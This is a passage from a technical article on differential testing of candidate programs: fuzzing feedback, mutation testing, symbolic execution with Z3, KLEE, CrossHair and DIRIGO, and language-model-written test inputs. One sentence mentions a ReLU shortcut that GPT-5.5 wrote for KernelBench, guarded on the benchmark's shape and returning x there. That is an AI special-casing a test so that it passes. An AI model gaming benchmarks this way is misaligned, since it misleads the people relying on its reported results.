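
| a | b | m | `m == M` | `x > M` | Candidate | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 10 | False | Not evaluated | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 7 | M | True | False | 35 | 35 |
| 2,147,483,649 | 3,221,225,471 | M | True | True | 1 | 1 |

The third test is hard to find by chance because random factors almost never trigger the final subtraction. In this test, the first fold gives 2³² − 1 and the second gives M + 1, so the subtraction leaves the correct answer, 1.

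All three tests pass, and a coverage report would show 100%, but the error appears only when x equals M. The condition `x > M` is then false, as it is in the second test, so an input with x = M covers no new branch. The driver would report the difference if the fuzzer happened to try such an input, but plain coverage feedback doesn't guide the search toward one. In Voas and Miller's terms, coverage measures execution but not infection or propagation.

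Comparison splitting narrows this gap. The program checks whether x is greater than M one byte at a time, starting with the highest byte and moving on only if the bytes are equal. The fuzzer therefore saves inputs for which x matches M in every byte but the last. If one of these inputs has b = 1, changing the last byte of a at random has a 1 in 256 chance of giving a = M.

### Conditions with several parts

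Coverage reports can also hide gaps inside a compound condition. *NEUROTESTGEN* (Zhang, Pham and colleagues, September 2026) describes a tool that uses a solver and a language model to write tests for Java methods. The paper reports that the tool covered an average of 88.9% of branches across 130 classes, and examines what it missed.

In one example, the tests for a class that encodes words by their sound covered 99% of lines and 93% of branches. One condition in the class checks whether an X is the last letter of a word and follows either a three-letter string ("IAU" or "EAU") or a two-letter one ("AU" or "OU"). The tests ran this condition without trying every combination of its parts. The tool treated the method as covered and gave the language model no further targets. A tester can avoid this by listing each part of a compound condition as a separate guard. Some combinations are impossible,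 however. Here, any word that passes the three-letter check also passes the two-letter one, because "IAU" and "EAU" both end in "AU".

It is also easy to mistake a rarely reached branch for an impossible one. Another of their examples is a method that computes the greatest common divisor of two 64-bit integers. It halves both numbers while both are even, counts the halvings in k, and reports an overflow if k reaches 63. Only one of the 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of arguments reaches the overflow branch. If both arguments are −2⁶³, the loop runs 63 times and the method correctly reports an overflow, since the answer, 2⁶³, is too large for the type. Zhang, Pham and colleagues say that the coverage report overstates the gap in the tests because k cannot be 63 on a path that skips the loop. They are right about that path, but their argument does not cover paths that enter the loop.

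### Feedback from killed mutants

*Guiding Greybox Fuzzing with Mutation Testing* (Vikram, Laybourn et al., 2023) presents Mu2, a fuzzer that looks for new branches and also runs each input on mutants of the program. An input *kills* a mutant if the mutant's output differs from the original program's, or if the mutant crashes or runs for too long. Mu2 saves any input that is the first to kill some mutant and uses it more often as a starting point for new inputs.

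One of Mu2's standard changes moves the boundary of a comparison, for example from `>` to `>=`. Changing `x > M` to `x >= M` happens to correct the candidate's error, so the mutant and the candidate give different outputs only when x equals M. Any input that kills this mutant also exposes the error. While the mutant survives, the tester knows that no test has tried x = M with m = M.

An input either kills a mutant or doesn't, so this feedback can't guide the search gradually towards x = M. Mu2 would need comparison splitting or a well-chosen seed to reach that value quickly. But the feedback does let Mu2 keep inputs that produce unusual values on paths it has already covered.

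Comparing outputs matters as much here as in other differential tests. Vikram and colleagues describe a mutant of a sorting routine that writes the number 1 into the list. Given 3, 2, 1, it returns 1, 1, 1, which is sorted, so a test that checks only the order would pass it. On average, comparing outputs caught 25% more mutants than looking only for crashes and failed checks.

Running every mutant on every input would be very slow. Mu2 skips mutants that an earlier input has killed, mutants whose changed line the input doesn't run, and mutants whose changed expression gives the same value as the original. A faster version then runs at most ten of the remaining mutants, choosing those it has run least often.

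Vikram and colleagues compared the faster version of Mu2 with Zest, a fuzzer guided by coverage alone, on five Java programs. Each fuzzer had 20 runs of 24 hours per program. Mu2's inputs killed significantly more mutants in four programs, up to 20% more, and about the same number in the fifth and largest. Branch coverage differed by less than 2% in most cases, so it would hardly have shown the improvement. In Jackson, a library that reads JSON data, 29 mutants were killed in every Mu2 run and in no Zest run. The comparison somewhat favours Mu2 because it searches for inputs that kill mutants, and the experiment didn't measure how many real errors either fuzzer would find.

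### Choosing settings and recognising a stalled search

The tester should first choose the seeds. If they know about a guard, they should include one seed that satisfies it and one that reaches the fallback. For the multiplication routine, these could be a = 5, b = 1, m = M and a = 5, b = 7, m = 10. The tester should also compile both the candidate and the reference with coverage instrumentation.

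In AFL++, compiling a second copy of the program with `AFL_LLVM_CMPLOG=1` enables CmpLog, and `AFL_LLVM_LAF_ALL=1` enables comparison splitting. The two techniques help with different guards, so a tester with several processor cores can use both.

Lemieux and Sen fuzzed large programs for 24 hours, while He and colleagues considered a minute enough for short contest programs. Dividing the time among several runs is better than relying on one, because coverage can vary greatly by chance. One FairFuzz run on xmllint covered 10,990 branches, while most runs averaged about 6,900.

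AFL++'s status screen, which AFL++'s *Afl Fuzz Approach* explains, shows the running time and the time since the last new find. A long gap between finds early in a run suggests that the search has stalled. Running the saved inputs again with a counter on each branch helps to find the cause:

| Sign | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| A known guard has never been true | The search has no slope towards it | A seed that satisfies the guard, CmpLog or comparison splitting |
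| One input satisfies the guard, but few inputs made from it do | Changes keep breaking the guard | Fixing those bytes in the driver |
| Most inputs fail the first validity check | The driver rarely builds valid inputs | Building valid inputs directly |
| The queue grows quickly, but coverage doesn't | The feedback counts trivial differences as new | Grouping outputs or counts more coarsely |

A search can also stop finding new coverage because every branch has run. This is weak evidence that the code is correct, as the three passing tests of the multiplication routine show. The tester should then add boundary values or use a solver to find inputs for particular values, such as x = M.

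Some testers respond to a stall by reducing the queue to a smaller set of inputs with the same coverage and restarting from it. According to the AFL++ FAQ, there is no consensus on whether this helps. In a differential test it can also do harm, because the reduction may discard an input with a valuable boundary value if a shorter input covers the same branches. The tester should therefore store boundary tests separately and run them every time.

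## Symbolic execution and equivalence checking

A fuzzer can cover every branch of the multiplication routine without trying an input for which x equals M. *Symbolic execution* can calculate such an input from the code. It runs the program on unknowns instead of numbers, so each variable holds a formula, and it records the condition for taking each branch. The conditions along one path form its *path condition*, which an input must satisfy to follow that path. A *solver* such as Z3 then searches for values that satisfy the path condition, or shows that none exist.

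### Solving the multiplication example

Let a, b and m be unknowns, p the product a × b, and x the value after both folds. The candidate has three paths:

| Path condition | Candidate returns | Reference returns | Can the outputs differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| m is neither 0 nor M | p mod m | p mod m | No |
| m = M and x > M | x − M | p mod M | No |
| m = M and x ≤ M | x | p mod M | Only if x = M |

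A tester could ask the solver for one input per path. This would produce a pair of factors with x > M, which random testing almost never finds. But for the path with x ≤ M, the solver could return a = 0 and b = 0, where both programs return 0. The three tests would then run every branch and pass.

To find the error, the tester instead adds the condition that the outputs differ. On the path with x ≤ M, the formula becomes m = M, x ≤ M and x ≠ p mod M. Folding preserves the remainder, so any x below M is the right answer. Every solution therefore has x = M, and the solver has to return one, such as a = M, b = 1.

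This Python script runs the query in Z3:

```python
from z3 import *

a, b, m = BitVecs("a b m", 32)
M = BitVecVal(0x7fffffff, 64)
p = ZeroExt(32, a) * ZeroExt(32, b)
x = (p & M) + LShR(p, 31)            # first fold
x = (x & M) + LShR(x, 31)            # second fold
candidate = If(UGT(x, M), x - M, x)
reference = URem(p, ZeroExt(32, m))

s = Solver()
s.add(m == 0x7fffffff, candidate != reference)
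if s.check() == sat:
    print(s.model())
```

`ZeroExt` widens the arguments to 64 bits, and `LShR`, `UGT` and `URem` are the unsigned shift, comparison and remainder operations. `If` puts both outcomes of `x > M` into one formula, so a single query covers the special case. To check the narrower contract, in which both factors must be less than m, the tester adds `ULT(a, m)` and `ULT(b, m)`, and the query then has no solution.

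A solver can end a query in three ways:

| Result | What the tester can conclude |
|---|---|
| Values that satisfy the formula | The programs disagree on this input, if running both confirms it |
| Proof that no values exist | The programs agree on every input the formula covers, if the formula describes them accurately |
| "Unknown", or no answer in time | Nothing |

You can check a witness quickly by running both programs on it. A "no solution" result is harder to check because it depends on every detail of the formula. For example, if the formula modeled 32-bit integers as unbounded, the check would miss any error caused by overflow.

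### Steering from a concrete run

In *concolic* execution (from "concrete" and "symbolic"), the tool first runs the program on actual numbers and records the path condition. It then negates one of the branch conditions, solves the new formula and runs the program on the solution. This new run should take the other side of that branch.

Godefroid, Klarlund and Sen, in *DART* (2005), illustrate this with a function that fails if x ≠ y and 2x = x + 10. Their tool started with the arbitrary values x = 269,167,349 and y = 889,801,541, so the path condition was x ≠ y and 2x ≠ x + 10. Negating the second condition and solving gave x = 10, and the second run reached the failure.

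When DART's solver can't handle an expression, such as the product of two unknowns, DART replaces the expression with its value from the current run. It also records that its search is no longer complete, so it doesn't report that it has explored every path. In the multiplication routine, DART would satisfy `m == M` on its second run, but it would replace a × b with a fixed number, which leaves no unknown in `x > M` to solve for.

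KLEE, a symbolic execution tool for C released in 2008, runs a program with unknowns in place of concrete inputs. When a branch can go either way, KLEE copies the program's state and follows both sides, so it never has to rerun the code before the branch. To compare two functions, a tester calls both with the same unknowns and asserts that the results are equal. On each path that reaches the assertion, KLEE checks whether any input would violate it.

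KLEE's developers demonstrated this on a remainder function that computes x mod y as `x & (y - 1)` if y is a power of two and divides otherwise. KLEE followed both paths and proved that the function agrees with ordinary division for every nonzero y. The developers also compared 67 standard command-line tools with the versions in BusyBox, a collection for small devices. Among other errors, they found that BusyBox's `comm`, a program for comparing files, treated two different files as identical.

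### Comparing Python functions with CrossHair

CrossHair makes the same kind of comparison for Python. It translates the paths of two functions into formulas for Z3 and looks for arguments on which the functions return different values, raise different exceptions or change the arguments differently.

*Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (Cho, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses CrossHair to choose among several programs that a language model wrote for the same task. The method first discards any program that fails the examples in the task description. It then compares each remaining program with one representative of each group found so far, starting with the largest group. The program joins the first group whose representative CrossHair can't distinguish from it, or starts a new group if there is none. The method returns the representative of the largest group.

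In one task, a program must choose numbers from a list so that their product is as large as possible. All ten programs passed the examples. CrossHair then found that on the list 0, 0, −1, one program returned 1 and another returned the correct answer, 0. The method ended with four groups, and all seven programs in the largest group were correct.

Across seven models of 4 to 20 billion parameters, with ten programs per task, the average share of tasks solved was:

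| Benchmark | Random choice | Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 75.4% | 82.6% | 87.3% |
| LiveCodeBench | 56.5% | 64.7% | 70.4% |

CrossHair has 15 seconds for each comparison and just under four seconds for each path. If it finds no disagreement in that time, the method treats the two programs as equivalent. This is a sensible rule for choosing a program, but it doesn't prove that the chosen program is correct. A program with a faulty special case stays in the same group as the correct ones if CrossHair doesn't reach that case in 15 seconds.

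Cho and colleagues found that these decisions were right 88% of the time on average for pairs with at least one correct program. In 5.6% of tasks for which the model had written at least two correct programs, the largest group consisted mostly of wrong programs, or contained a correct program but had a wrong representative. The method also cannot detect a misunderstanding that most of the programs share, unless the examples reveal it.

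The input contract also matters here. LiveCodeBench tasks usually state limits on their inputs, such as a list of 1 to 13 numbers from −9 to 9, and the method passes these limits to Z3. Without them, the accuracy of pairwise decisions on LiveCodeBench fell from 87% to 72%, though the share of tasks solved hardly changed. Accuracy fell partly because CrossHair could find an input on which two correct programs gave different outputs, even though neither had to handle that input.

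### Similar coverage, different errors

Symbolic execution can expose errors that other tests miss, even when its tests cover no more of the code. Entin, Gu and colleagues (2026) found this in *SEDCoT*, where they used language models to translate 319 small programs from COBOL, an old business language, into C. The symbolic execution tool KLEE can't read COBOL, so they ran it on the output of GnuCOBOL, a compiler that converts COBOL into accurate but barely readable C. Language models used the COBOL source to write a separate set of tests.

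KLEE's tests covered 85% of lines and 47% of branches on average, and the models' tests covered about 88% and 52%. Both sets exposed many of the same errors in the translations, but KLEE's exposed more errors that the models' tests missed than vice versa. Entin and colleagues attribute this to KLEE's tendency to produce malformed text, control characters and extreme values. If a translation reads text into an eight-character buffer without checking its length, a string that overflows the buffer can expose the error even though it runs the same lines as "hello".

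The models then used failing tests to repair their translations. To measure the results, Entin and colleagues ran each program on 500 new inputs and counted how often its output matched the original's:

| Tests used for the repair | Gemma 3 | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.3 | Qwen 2.5 Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the language model | 48.8% | 54.7% | 51.3% | 50.3% |
| Generated by KLEE | 60.1% | 66.3% | 59.4% | 63.0% |
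| Both | 57.9% | 71.8% | 60.7% | 66.8% |

The comparison probably favours KLEE, because many of the 500 inputs contained extra spaces, truncated text or non-printable characters. A program written for well-formed input may not be required to handle such inputs. The language models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may write better tests. KLEE was limited to 20 minutes per program and produced tests for 292 of the 319 programs. Even so, these results are a reason to use both kinds of test and not to choose between them by coverage.

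### One output position, all possible inputs

A GPU kernel may read and write millions of numbers, far too many for a single formula. *The Output-Space Hypothesis* (Biberstein, Devietti and Naik, 2026) avoids this problem by checking one number in the output at a time. Its tool, DIRIGO, fixes one output position and uses Z3 to look for any input that makes the candidate and the reference differ there, whereas an ordinary differential test fixes the input and compares every output position.

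This works well for errors that only an unusual input triggers but that then affect most of the output. One of the machine-written kernels they examined has such an error. Its KernelBench task is to compute a convolution, take the smallest of 16 values at each of 64 heights, add up the 64 minima, apply GELU and add a constant. GELU(x) is x multiplied by the probability that a standard normal variable is less than x. It is close to x for large positive numbers and almost 0 for numbers below −4.

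The kernel divides the sum among 256 threads, then uses a loop to combine their partial sums in pairs, which should reduce them from 256 to 128, then 64, then 32. A final stage adds the last 32. But the loop stops one step early, with 64 partial sums left, and the final stage reads only half of them, so the kernel adds only 32 of the 64 minima.

KernelBench's random inputs hide this. After the convolution, the values are centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.13, so the smallest of 16 is usually between −0.4 and −0.1. Adding 32 such minima gives a total between about −10 and −4, and adding all 64 gives an even lower one. GELU turns both totals into almost 0. The effect is easiest to see if all 64 minima are equal:

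| Each minimum | Correct sum | Kernel's sum | GELU of correct sum | GELU of kernel's sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.23 | −14.7 | −7.4 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| −0.05 | −3.2 | −1.6 | −0.002 | **−0.088** |
| 0.1 | 6.4 | 3.2 | 6.4 | **3.2** |

Biberstein and colleagues simulated 400,000 output positions with the benchmark's inputs. The largest difference was 0.0005, a twentieth of the 0.01 tolerance. The faulty loop runs in every test and produces a wrong sum, so in Voas and Miller's terms, the error executes and infects but doesn't propagate.

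For DIRIGO, any output position will do. If S(H) is the sum of the first H minima for that position, Z3 has to find values for which

GELU(S(64)) + constant ≠ GELU(S(32)) + constant.

DIRIGO can also require the difference to exceed the tolerance, so that an ordinary test will show it.

### How DIRIGO obtains the formula

DIRIGO first runs the candidate and the reference and records the operations each performs. The faulty kernel alone uses 2,097,152 threads, too many to analyse individually. DIRIGO therefore treats the thread number as an unknown, so one symbolic run covers all threads. It splits the run only where the code treats some threads differently, for instance when only the first 64 threads load data. The median kernel needed three symbolic runs.

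Next, DIRIGO chooses an output position, determines which thread wrote it and works backwards to the inputs that affect it. With the position and the array sizes fixed, every memory address and loop limit becomes a known number. This leaves a formula in the input values, which is much easier for Z3 to solve. If the formula for a disagreement has no solution, the candidate is correct at that position for all inputs, provided DIRIGO's model of the program is accurate. If Z3 finds a solution, DIRIGO runs both real programs on it to confirm the difference.

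### Results on 6,988 kernels

Biberstein and colleagues ran DIRIGO on 6,988 machine-written programs from a public collection, all of which had passed KernelBench's differential tests:

| Result | Programs |
|---|---|
| Buggy | 600 |
| Correct at every position checked (at least five) | 3,341 |
| Ran out of time | 1,175 |
| Unsupported | 1,872 |

The 600 are 8.6% of all the programs, but 15% of those for which DIRIGO reached a verdict. Only 226 of them give wrong outputs with a confirmed witness. The other 374 break the rules of GPU programming, for example by letting one thread read a value while another is still writing it. Such a program may give the right answer on only some runs. Nvidia's checking tool reported a problem in 295 of the 600. Because the collection contains many near-copies, the 600 programs contain fewer than 600 separate mistakes, spread over 68 of the 100 tasks.

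DIRIGO found 600 bugs, 97.3% of them within two minutes of starting. The 1,175 programs that ran out of time may contain other bugs that take longer to find. In another 221 cases, Z3 reported a disagreement that DIRIGO couldn't reproduce on the real programs, so it didn't count them as bugs.

Checking a few positions is enough only if errors affect much of the output. Of the 226 wrong-output bugs, 218 appeared at the first position DIRIGO tried, and 213 appeared at every position sampled. These figures are partly circular because sampling positions is more likely to find widespread errors. Stronger evidence comes from 1,646 programs that DIRIGO checked at every position and found correct.

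Some errors affect only a few output positions, such as two bugs that appeared at about 0.3% and 0.1% of them. DIRIGO found these bugs after checking 32 and 1,289 positions because it first tries positions written by the first and last threads, then at least one for each group of threads that the code treats differently. Checking positions in order missed both bugs, after 668 and 9,083 positions. Biberstein and colleagues estimate that checking every position would take seven years for some programs.

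### Guards that depend on shapes or values

DIRIGO assumes that for a given set of array sizes, a program performs the same operations whatever values the arrays contain. The ReLU shortcut that GPT-5.5 wrote for KernelBench meets this condition because its guard tests only the shape. At the benchmark's shape, the candidate returns x and the reference returns the larger of x and 0, so any negative x shows that they differ. The fallback for other shapes would need a separate check.

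A guard on values breaks the assumption, so DIRIGO runs each program several times on different inputs and checks that the recorded operations match. But suppose the code that launches the kernels has a special case for arrays whose first number is exactly 0.7315. The guard would almost certainly be false in every run, so the recordings would match and DIRIGO would analyse only the fallback. It could then find every output position correct even though the special case is wrong. DIRIGO therefore can't certify code with such guards, and the tester has to look for them in the source.

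A comparison that only selects between two results, as in "the larger of x and 0", doesn't cause this problem, because both results stay in the formula and Z3 checks both.

### Too many paths

Each independent branch can double the number of paths, so forty such branches can produce more than a trillion. In *Compositional Dynamic Test Generation*, Godefroid notes that running every feasible path doesn't scale to large programs, and proposes generating tests from analyses of smaller parts. Two functions with 1,000 paths each can have a million combined paths when run in sequence, but analysing them separately involves only 2,000 paths.

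Another remedy is to combine paths in one formula, as `If` does in the Z3 script. This reduces the number of queries, but each is larger and may take the solver longer.

Linked data structures add more paths, because each pointer could lead to any object or to none. In *Defusing Logic Bombs in Symbolic Execution with LLM-Generated Ghost Code*, Bouras and Mechtaev (2026) present Gordian, a tool that uses a language model to list a few typical shapes, such as a chain or a ring, and leaves the stored values unknown. In their example, a function processes a list only if its nodes form a ring. KLEE didn't reach the processing code in 10 minutes, while Gordian covered all of it in 2 seconds. Gordian can miss an error that needs a shape the model didn't list.

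### Loops and long sequences of calls

If the input determines how often a loop repeats, each number of repetitions is a separate path. Tools therefore usually stop at a limit, and their results don't cover longer runs. The same applies to an object whose state depends on earlier calls, such as a gift card with a balance.

In *FCP*, Shashank (2026) translated Python programs into formulas for Z3 and checked them against formally stated requirements instead of a reference. In 1,535 checks, up to 3.6 million test calls per task had found no violation. Z3 proved that the requirement held for all inputs in 1,517 of these checks and found violations in seven. One was in a program that hides the digits of card numbers. It recognised digits with Python's `isdigit`, which also accepts superscripts such as ², and none of the 131,613 test calls had exposed the error.

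The remaining 11 checks passed only for sequences up to a certain length, and four of the requirements they tested turned out to be false. These four concerned three versions of a gift-card program whose balance gradually drifted. They held for every sequence of up to 10 calls but failed at calls 21, 41 and 4,155.

*Induction* can remove the limit. The tool looks for a property that holds at the start and that every call preserves, such as "the balance is between $0 and $500". The property then holds after any number of calls, and the tool can use it to prove the requirement. Finding a suitable property is difficult. The tool found none for 7 of the 11 checks, although the requirements may well be true.

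### Floating point

A formula that reproduces floating-point rounding exactly is much harder to solve than one for integers. Bouras and Mechtaev ran KLEE-Float, a version of KLEE that uses such formulas, on 78 functions from a mathematical library. It produced about a fifth as many tests as standard KLEE and covered 57% of the lines, while standard KLEE covered 70%. Part of the difference is because KLEE-Float is based on a nine-year-old version of KLEE.

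DIRIGO treats floating-point numbers as real numbers, which keeps the formulas simple and avoids reporting harmless rounding differences, but also hides harmful rounding errors. For example, the variance formula that lost precision in the *KernelBench-Verified* tests is correct for real numbers, so DIRIGO would find no difference. A tester who uses it still needs ordinary tests with very large, very small and nearly equal values.

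Shashank's tool does not translate floating-point programs into formulas. It still runs them on its large sets of test calls, but proves nothing about other inputs.

### Multiplication and functions that are hard to invert

Solvers often represent each bit of an integer separately, which makes multiplication slow. Shashank found that such solvers ran out of time when two formulas contained the same product in a different order, s × (100 − p) and (100 − p) × s. Using ordinary integer arithmetic solved the problem because both expressions then become the same polynomial. This change is safe only if the numbers can't overflow.

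If the query for the multiplication routine takes too long, the tester can add `b == 1`, which removes the multiplication and still leaves a witness. This helps find the error, but it doesn't show that a corrected version is right for other values of b. To check those, the tester can replace the product p with an arbitrary 64-bit number. If the corrected special case agrees with the reference for every such number, it also agrees for every product. With the faulty version, the solver might return a p that isn't the product of two 32-bit numbers, such as (2³² + 1) × M, so the tester has to find two 32-bit factors of p before treating it as a witness.

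Gordian extends this idea to other difficult code. It replaces the code's result with an unknown, uses the solver to find a suitable value, and then works back to an input with an inverse function that a language model wrote. Suppose a branch requires (x² + 6) mod 97 to equal 42 and x to be greater than 20. The inverse function tries the numbers from 0 to 96 and finds that 6 and 91 give 42, but only 91 is greater than 20. If an exact inverse isn't possible, the language model can write an approximate one or a simpler substitute for the difficult code.

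Bouras and Mechtaev tested Gordian on 53 small C programs called "logic bombs", each with a branch behind a condition designed to defeat symbolic execution. Gordian reached up to 50 of these branches, depending on the language model. The versions of KLEE reached at most 21, and a tool that uses a language model instead of a solver reached at most 35.

The inverse functions are often wrong. In a sample of 100 attempts, 45 led to an input that reached the branch, and 22 failed because the function was neither an inverse nor a usable approximation. Gordian runs the original program on every input it produces, so a bad inverse wastes time without causing a false alarm. But if Gordian finds no input, the branch may still be reachable.

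None of these methods can find an input that satisfies a guard comparing the input's cryptographic hash with a stored value, because cryptographic hash functions are designed to be infeasible to invert. A tester who sees the guard in the source can force the special case to run and study what it does, but still has no input that triggers it in the unmodified candidate.

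## Adversarial inputs written by language models

A language model can suggest test inputs based on the task description, the source code and what it has learned about common programming mistakes, without the formula that a solver needs. A suggestion alone is not evidence of a bug, but a tester can run the candidate and the reference on it and compare their outputs.

### Inputs, generators and reading the candidate

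The simplest approach is to ask a language model to write the inputs themselves. The model can imitate the examples in a task description and add cases such as an empty list. This works for small inputs, but a list of 100,000 numbers would be slow and expensive to write out, and one missing number could make it invalid.

Asking the model for a program that generates inputs avoids this problem. The tester pays for the program once and can run it thousands of times at any size. For the multiplication routine, a model that knows the folding method might suspect that a programmer would mishandle a result equal to M, and write:

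```python
def boundary_input():
    a = random.choice([M, 2 * M])
    b = random.randrange(1, 2**32)
    return a, b, M
```

Every input from this function exposes the error, even though the model hasn't seen the candidate program. But the model could hardly guess that a candidate has a special case for an arbitrary modulus such as 1,234,577. To reach such a case, it has to read the candidate and write inputs that target its branches.

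Reading the candidate program costs more because the model has to do it again for each one. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) spent an average of $0.23 per programming problem on tests that work for any candidate. In *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a model studied each program and ran its own tests on it. The paper's figures for three benchmarks imply a cost of about $9 per program. Those programs were changes to large software projects, so reading the candidate accounts for only part of the difference.

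### Checking what the model writes

A model can also write the expected output for each input, but these outputs are often wrong. In *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked models for 50 complete tests per problem and found that few passed a check against a correct solution. The tests that passed often caught less than 60% of wrong programs. When a correct solution is available, running it is a more reliable way to get the outputs, and the model is needed only for the inputs.

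The reference may also return an answer for an input that the contract forbids, so the tester has to check the contract first. HardTestGen and *Themis*, a similar system by Ye, Liu and colleagues, have the model write a *validator*, a function that checks an input's format, ranges and internal relations. *Themis* then runs the reference on the valid inputs and discards those that have no solution or take too long.

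A faulty validator can reject the inputs that reach a special case. For example, if the contract allows lists of length 1 but the validator requires at least two items, it will discard every test of the code that handles single-item lists. The tester should therefore run the validator on values just inside and just outside each limit in the contract before relying on it.

HardTestGen runs up to eight accepted human solutions on each input and relies on two of them if they agree on more than 90% of the inputs. Any input on which they disagree is worth checking, because it may be invalid or may have exposed a rare error in an accepted solution. About a quarter of the problems allow several correct outputs, such as the same items in any order, and for these problems the model also writes a function to compare outputs.

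### HardTestGen's four sources

HardTestGen gets its inputs from four sources:

| Source | What the model writes | Number of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Small inputs that imitate the task's examples | 10 |
| Random | A function that draws inputs within the permitted ranges | 20 |
| By answer | One function for each kind of answer, such as "yes" and "no" | 10 per answer |
| Aimed at wrong solutions | One function for each situation in which a plausible wrong solution would fail | 10 per situation |

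When a problem has only a few possible answers, generating inputs for each answer replaces random generation. If nearly every random input has the answer "yes", a program that always prints "yes" could pass the tests.

For the last source, the model first describes several flawed programs, such as one that ignores a constraint, and then works out where each would fail. For example, a program might add up the distances from every node of a tree to its root by walking the whole path from each node. It finishes quickly on random trees, which are shallow, but may exceed the time limit on a tree that is one long chain.

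He and colleagues measured *precision*, the percentage of programs passing the tests that were actually correct, and *recall*, the percentage of correct programs that passed. They took the true verdicts from the contest websites' own tests. The table shows average precision for two earlier test sets, TACO and CodeContests, and for HardTestGen as they added sources:

| Author of the programs | TACO | CodeContests | Direct only | Plus random or by answer | All sources |
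|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 61% | 52% | 42% | 65% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 70% | 62% | 53% | 73% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 85% | 81% | 91% | 93% |
| People | 81% | 78% | 63% | 77% | 79% |

Inputs that the model wrote directly did worst, though there were also fewer of them. Adding the generators aimed at wrong solutions raised precision by 15 percentage points for the weakest model, but by only about two for GPT-4o and people. With all sources, recall was 92% to 96%, compared with 75% to 81% for TACO.

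The rows aren't directly comparable, because precision also depends on how many of the programs were incorrect. Some of the improvement comes from catching slow programs, which HardTestGen's larger inputs are good at. Exceeding the time limit accounted for 30% of the models' incorrect programs and 15% of the human ones. The gain should be smaller for a tester who cares only about wrong outputs.

For human-written programs, TACO had slightly higher precision than HardTestGen but rejected many more correct programs. On the hardest problems, 44% of the Qwen2.5-Coder-7B programs that passed all of HardTestGen's tests were wrong.

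### Many wrong programs or one given program

*Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (Yang, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) measures how well language models write inputs that catch most of a large collection of wrong programs and, separately, inputs that expose the error in a particular one. Its benchmark, TestCase-Eval, has 500 contest problems from 2024, each with 200 wrong programs written by people.

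In the coverage task, a model receives only the problem and writes up to 20 inputs. Its score is the percentage of the wrong programs that at least one input exposes. In the exposure task, it also receives one wrong program and gets one attempt to write an input that makes that program fail.

| Test writer | Coverage with 1 input | Coverage with 20 inputs | Exposure of a given program |
|---|---|---|---|
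| Human experts | 56.2% | 97.2% | 93.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.8% | 95.7% | 43.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.3% | 80.0% | 36.5% |

With 20 inputs, Qwen3-32B nearly matched the experts at coverage, but it exposed less than half as many of the given programs. Seeing the code raised the experts' success with one input from 56% to 93%, but both models did worse with the code than without it. The two tasks used different samples of programs, so the code may not have made the models worse, but they gained little from it.

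The exposure score matters more than coverage for a tester looking for errors behind narrow guards, because test inputs can achieve high coverage without triggering a special case that only one candidate has.

The human scores come from two experienced contestants on 20 problems. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and today's models are much better at understanding code. A model that can run the candidate and try again should also do better than one with a single attempt.

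### Learning from human mistakes

A tester can give a model real wrong solutions instead of relying on it to generate them. Ma and colleagues' method, SAGA, gives a model ten correct human solutions to a problem, along with wrong submissions that are each paired with the same person's corrected version. The model looks for limits and special cases that the correct solutions handle, and for inputs on which a wrong submission and its corrected version produce different outputs. It then writes scripts that generate such inputs and check that they are valid.

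Ma and colleagues compared SAGA with other methods on 270 recent contest problems, with an average of 41 wrong submissions each. Each method produced 50 tests per problem:

| Method | Wrong programs rejected | Problems with every wrong program rejected |
|---|---|---|
| TestChain, in which the model writes inputs and outputs | 68.3% | 11.9% |
| Random inputs | 81.1% | 16.7% |
| SAGA | 90.6% | 32.6% |

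Even with SAGA, two thirds of the problems had at least one wrong program that passed every test. If each wrong program had an independent 90.6% chance of rejection, the tests would reject all 41 in only about 2% of problems. The actual figure is about one third because the misses are concentrated in certain problems. A high average rejection rate can therefore hide problems with poor tests.

More tests of the same kind may not help much, because tests from one generator tend to catch the same programs. Ma and colleagues estimate that the detection rate levels off at about

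1 − (1 − p)^(1/ρ),

where p is the average chance that one test catches a wrong program and ρ measures how strongly the tests' results are correlated. If p is 0.3 and ρ is 0.2, the limit is 83%, whereas independent tests would approach 100%. In their experiments with random inputs, the rate did level off below 100%. At that point, writing a different generator is more useful than drawing more inputs from the same one.

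### Typical inputs and shared blind spots

Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) note in *The Imitation Game* that language models favour simpler numbers when they write test data. A tester who wants random values should have the model write code that calls a random number generator, and add a pool of boundary values separately.

A model that overlooks a case when writing a program may also overlook it when writing the tests. Ma and colleagues found that models' solutions passed the models' own tests more often than they passed the official contest tests. They see this as a sign that the programs and tests miss the same cases, but generally weak tests would produce the same result. Comparing tests from the model that wrote the program with tests from a different model would distinguish between the two explanations.

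There is better evidence that models' mistakes resemble one another. The errors in model-written programs formed tight clusters, while human errors were much more varied, and tests built from model-generated data missed far more of the human errors. Scores such as Themis's 93% detection rate may therefore not hold for human errors, because Ye and colleagues measured that rate on wrong programs written by models.

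Official tests sometimes catch errors that model-generated tests miss. Ma and colleagues took model-written solutions that had passed the tests in LiveCodeBench and submitted them to the contest website LeetCode, which found errors in 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of the solutions to hard problems. Using a different model to write the tests, supplying human mistakes as SAGA does, or generating tests with a solver reduces the risk that one model's habits determine both the program and its tests.

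### Writing a case for each decision point

A more systematic approach is to have the model analyse the code before it writes any inputs. MIMIC, a September 2026 system by Zhang and colleagues, does this to turn programming problems into training data for reasoning. The model first reads an accepted solution and lists its *decision points*, such as branch conditions, loop limits and special cases. For each one, it states what triggers the behaviour and what pattern of inputs would trigger it reliably.

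The model then writes five small basic cases, one fixed case for each of the five most important branches, and a generator for each pattern, from which MIMIC draws ten random cases. Running the accepted solution on each input gives the expected output.

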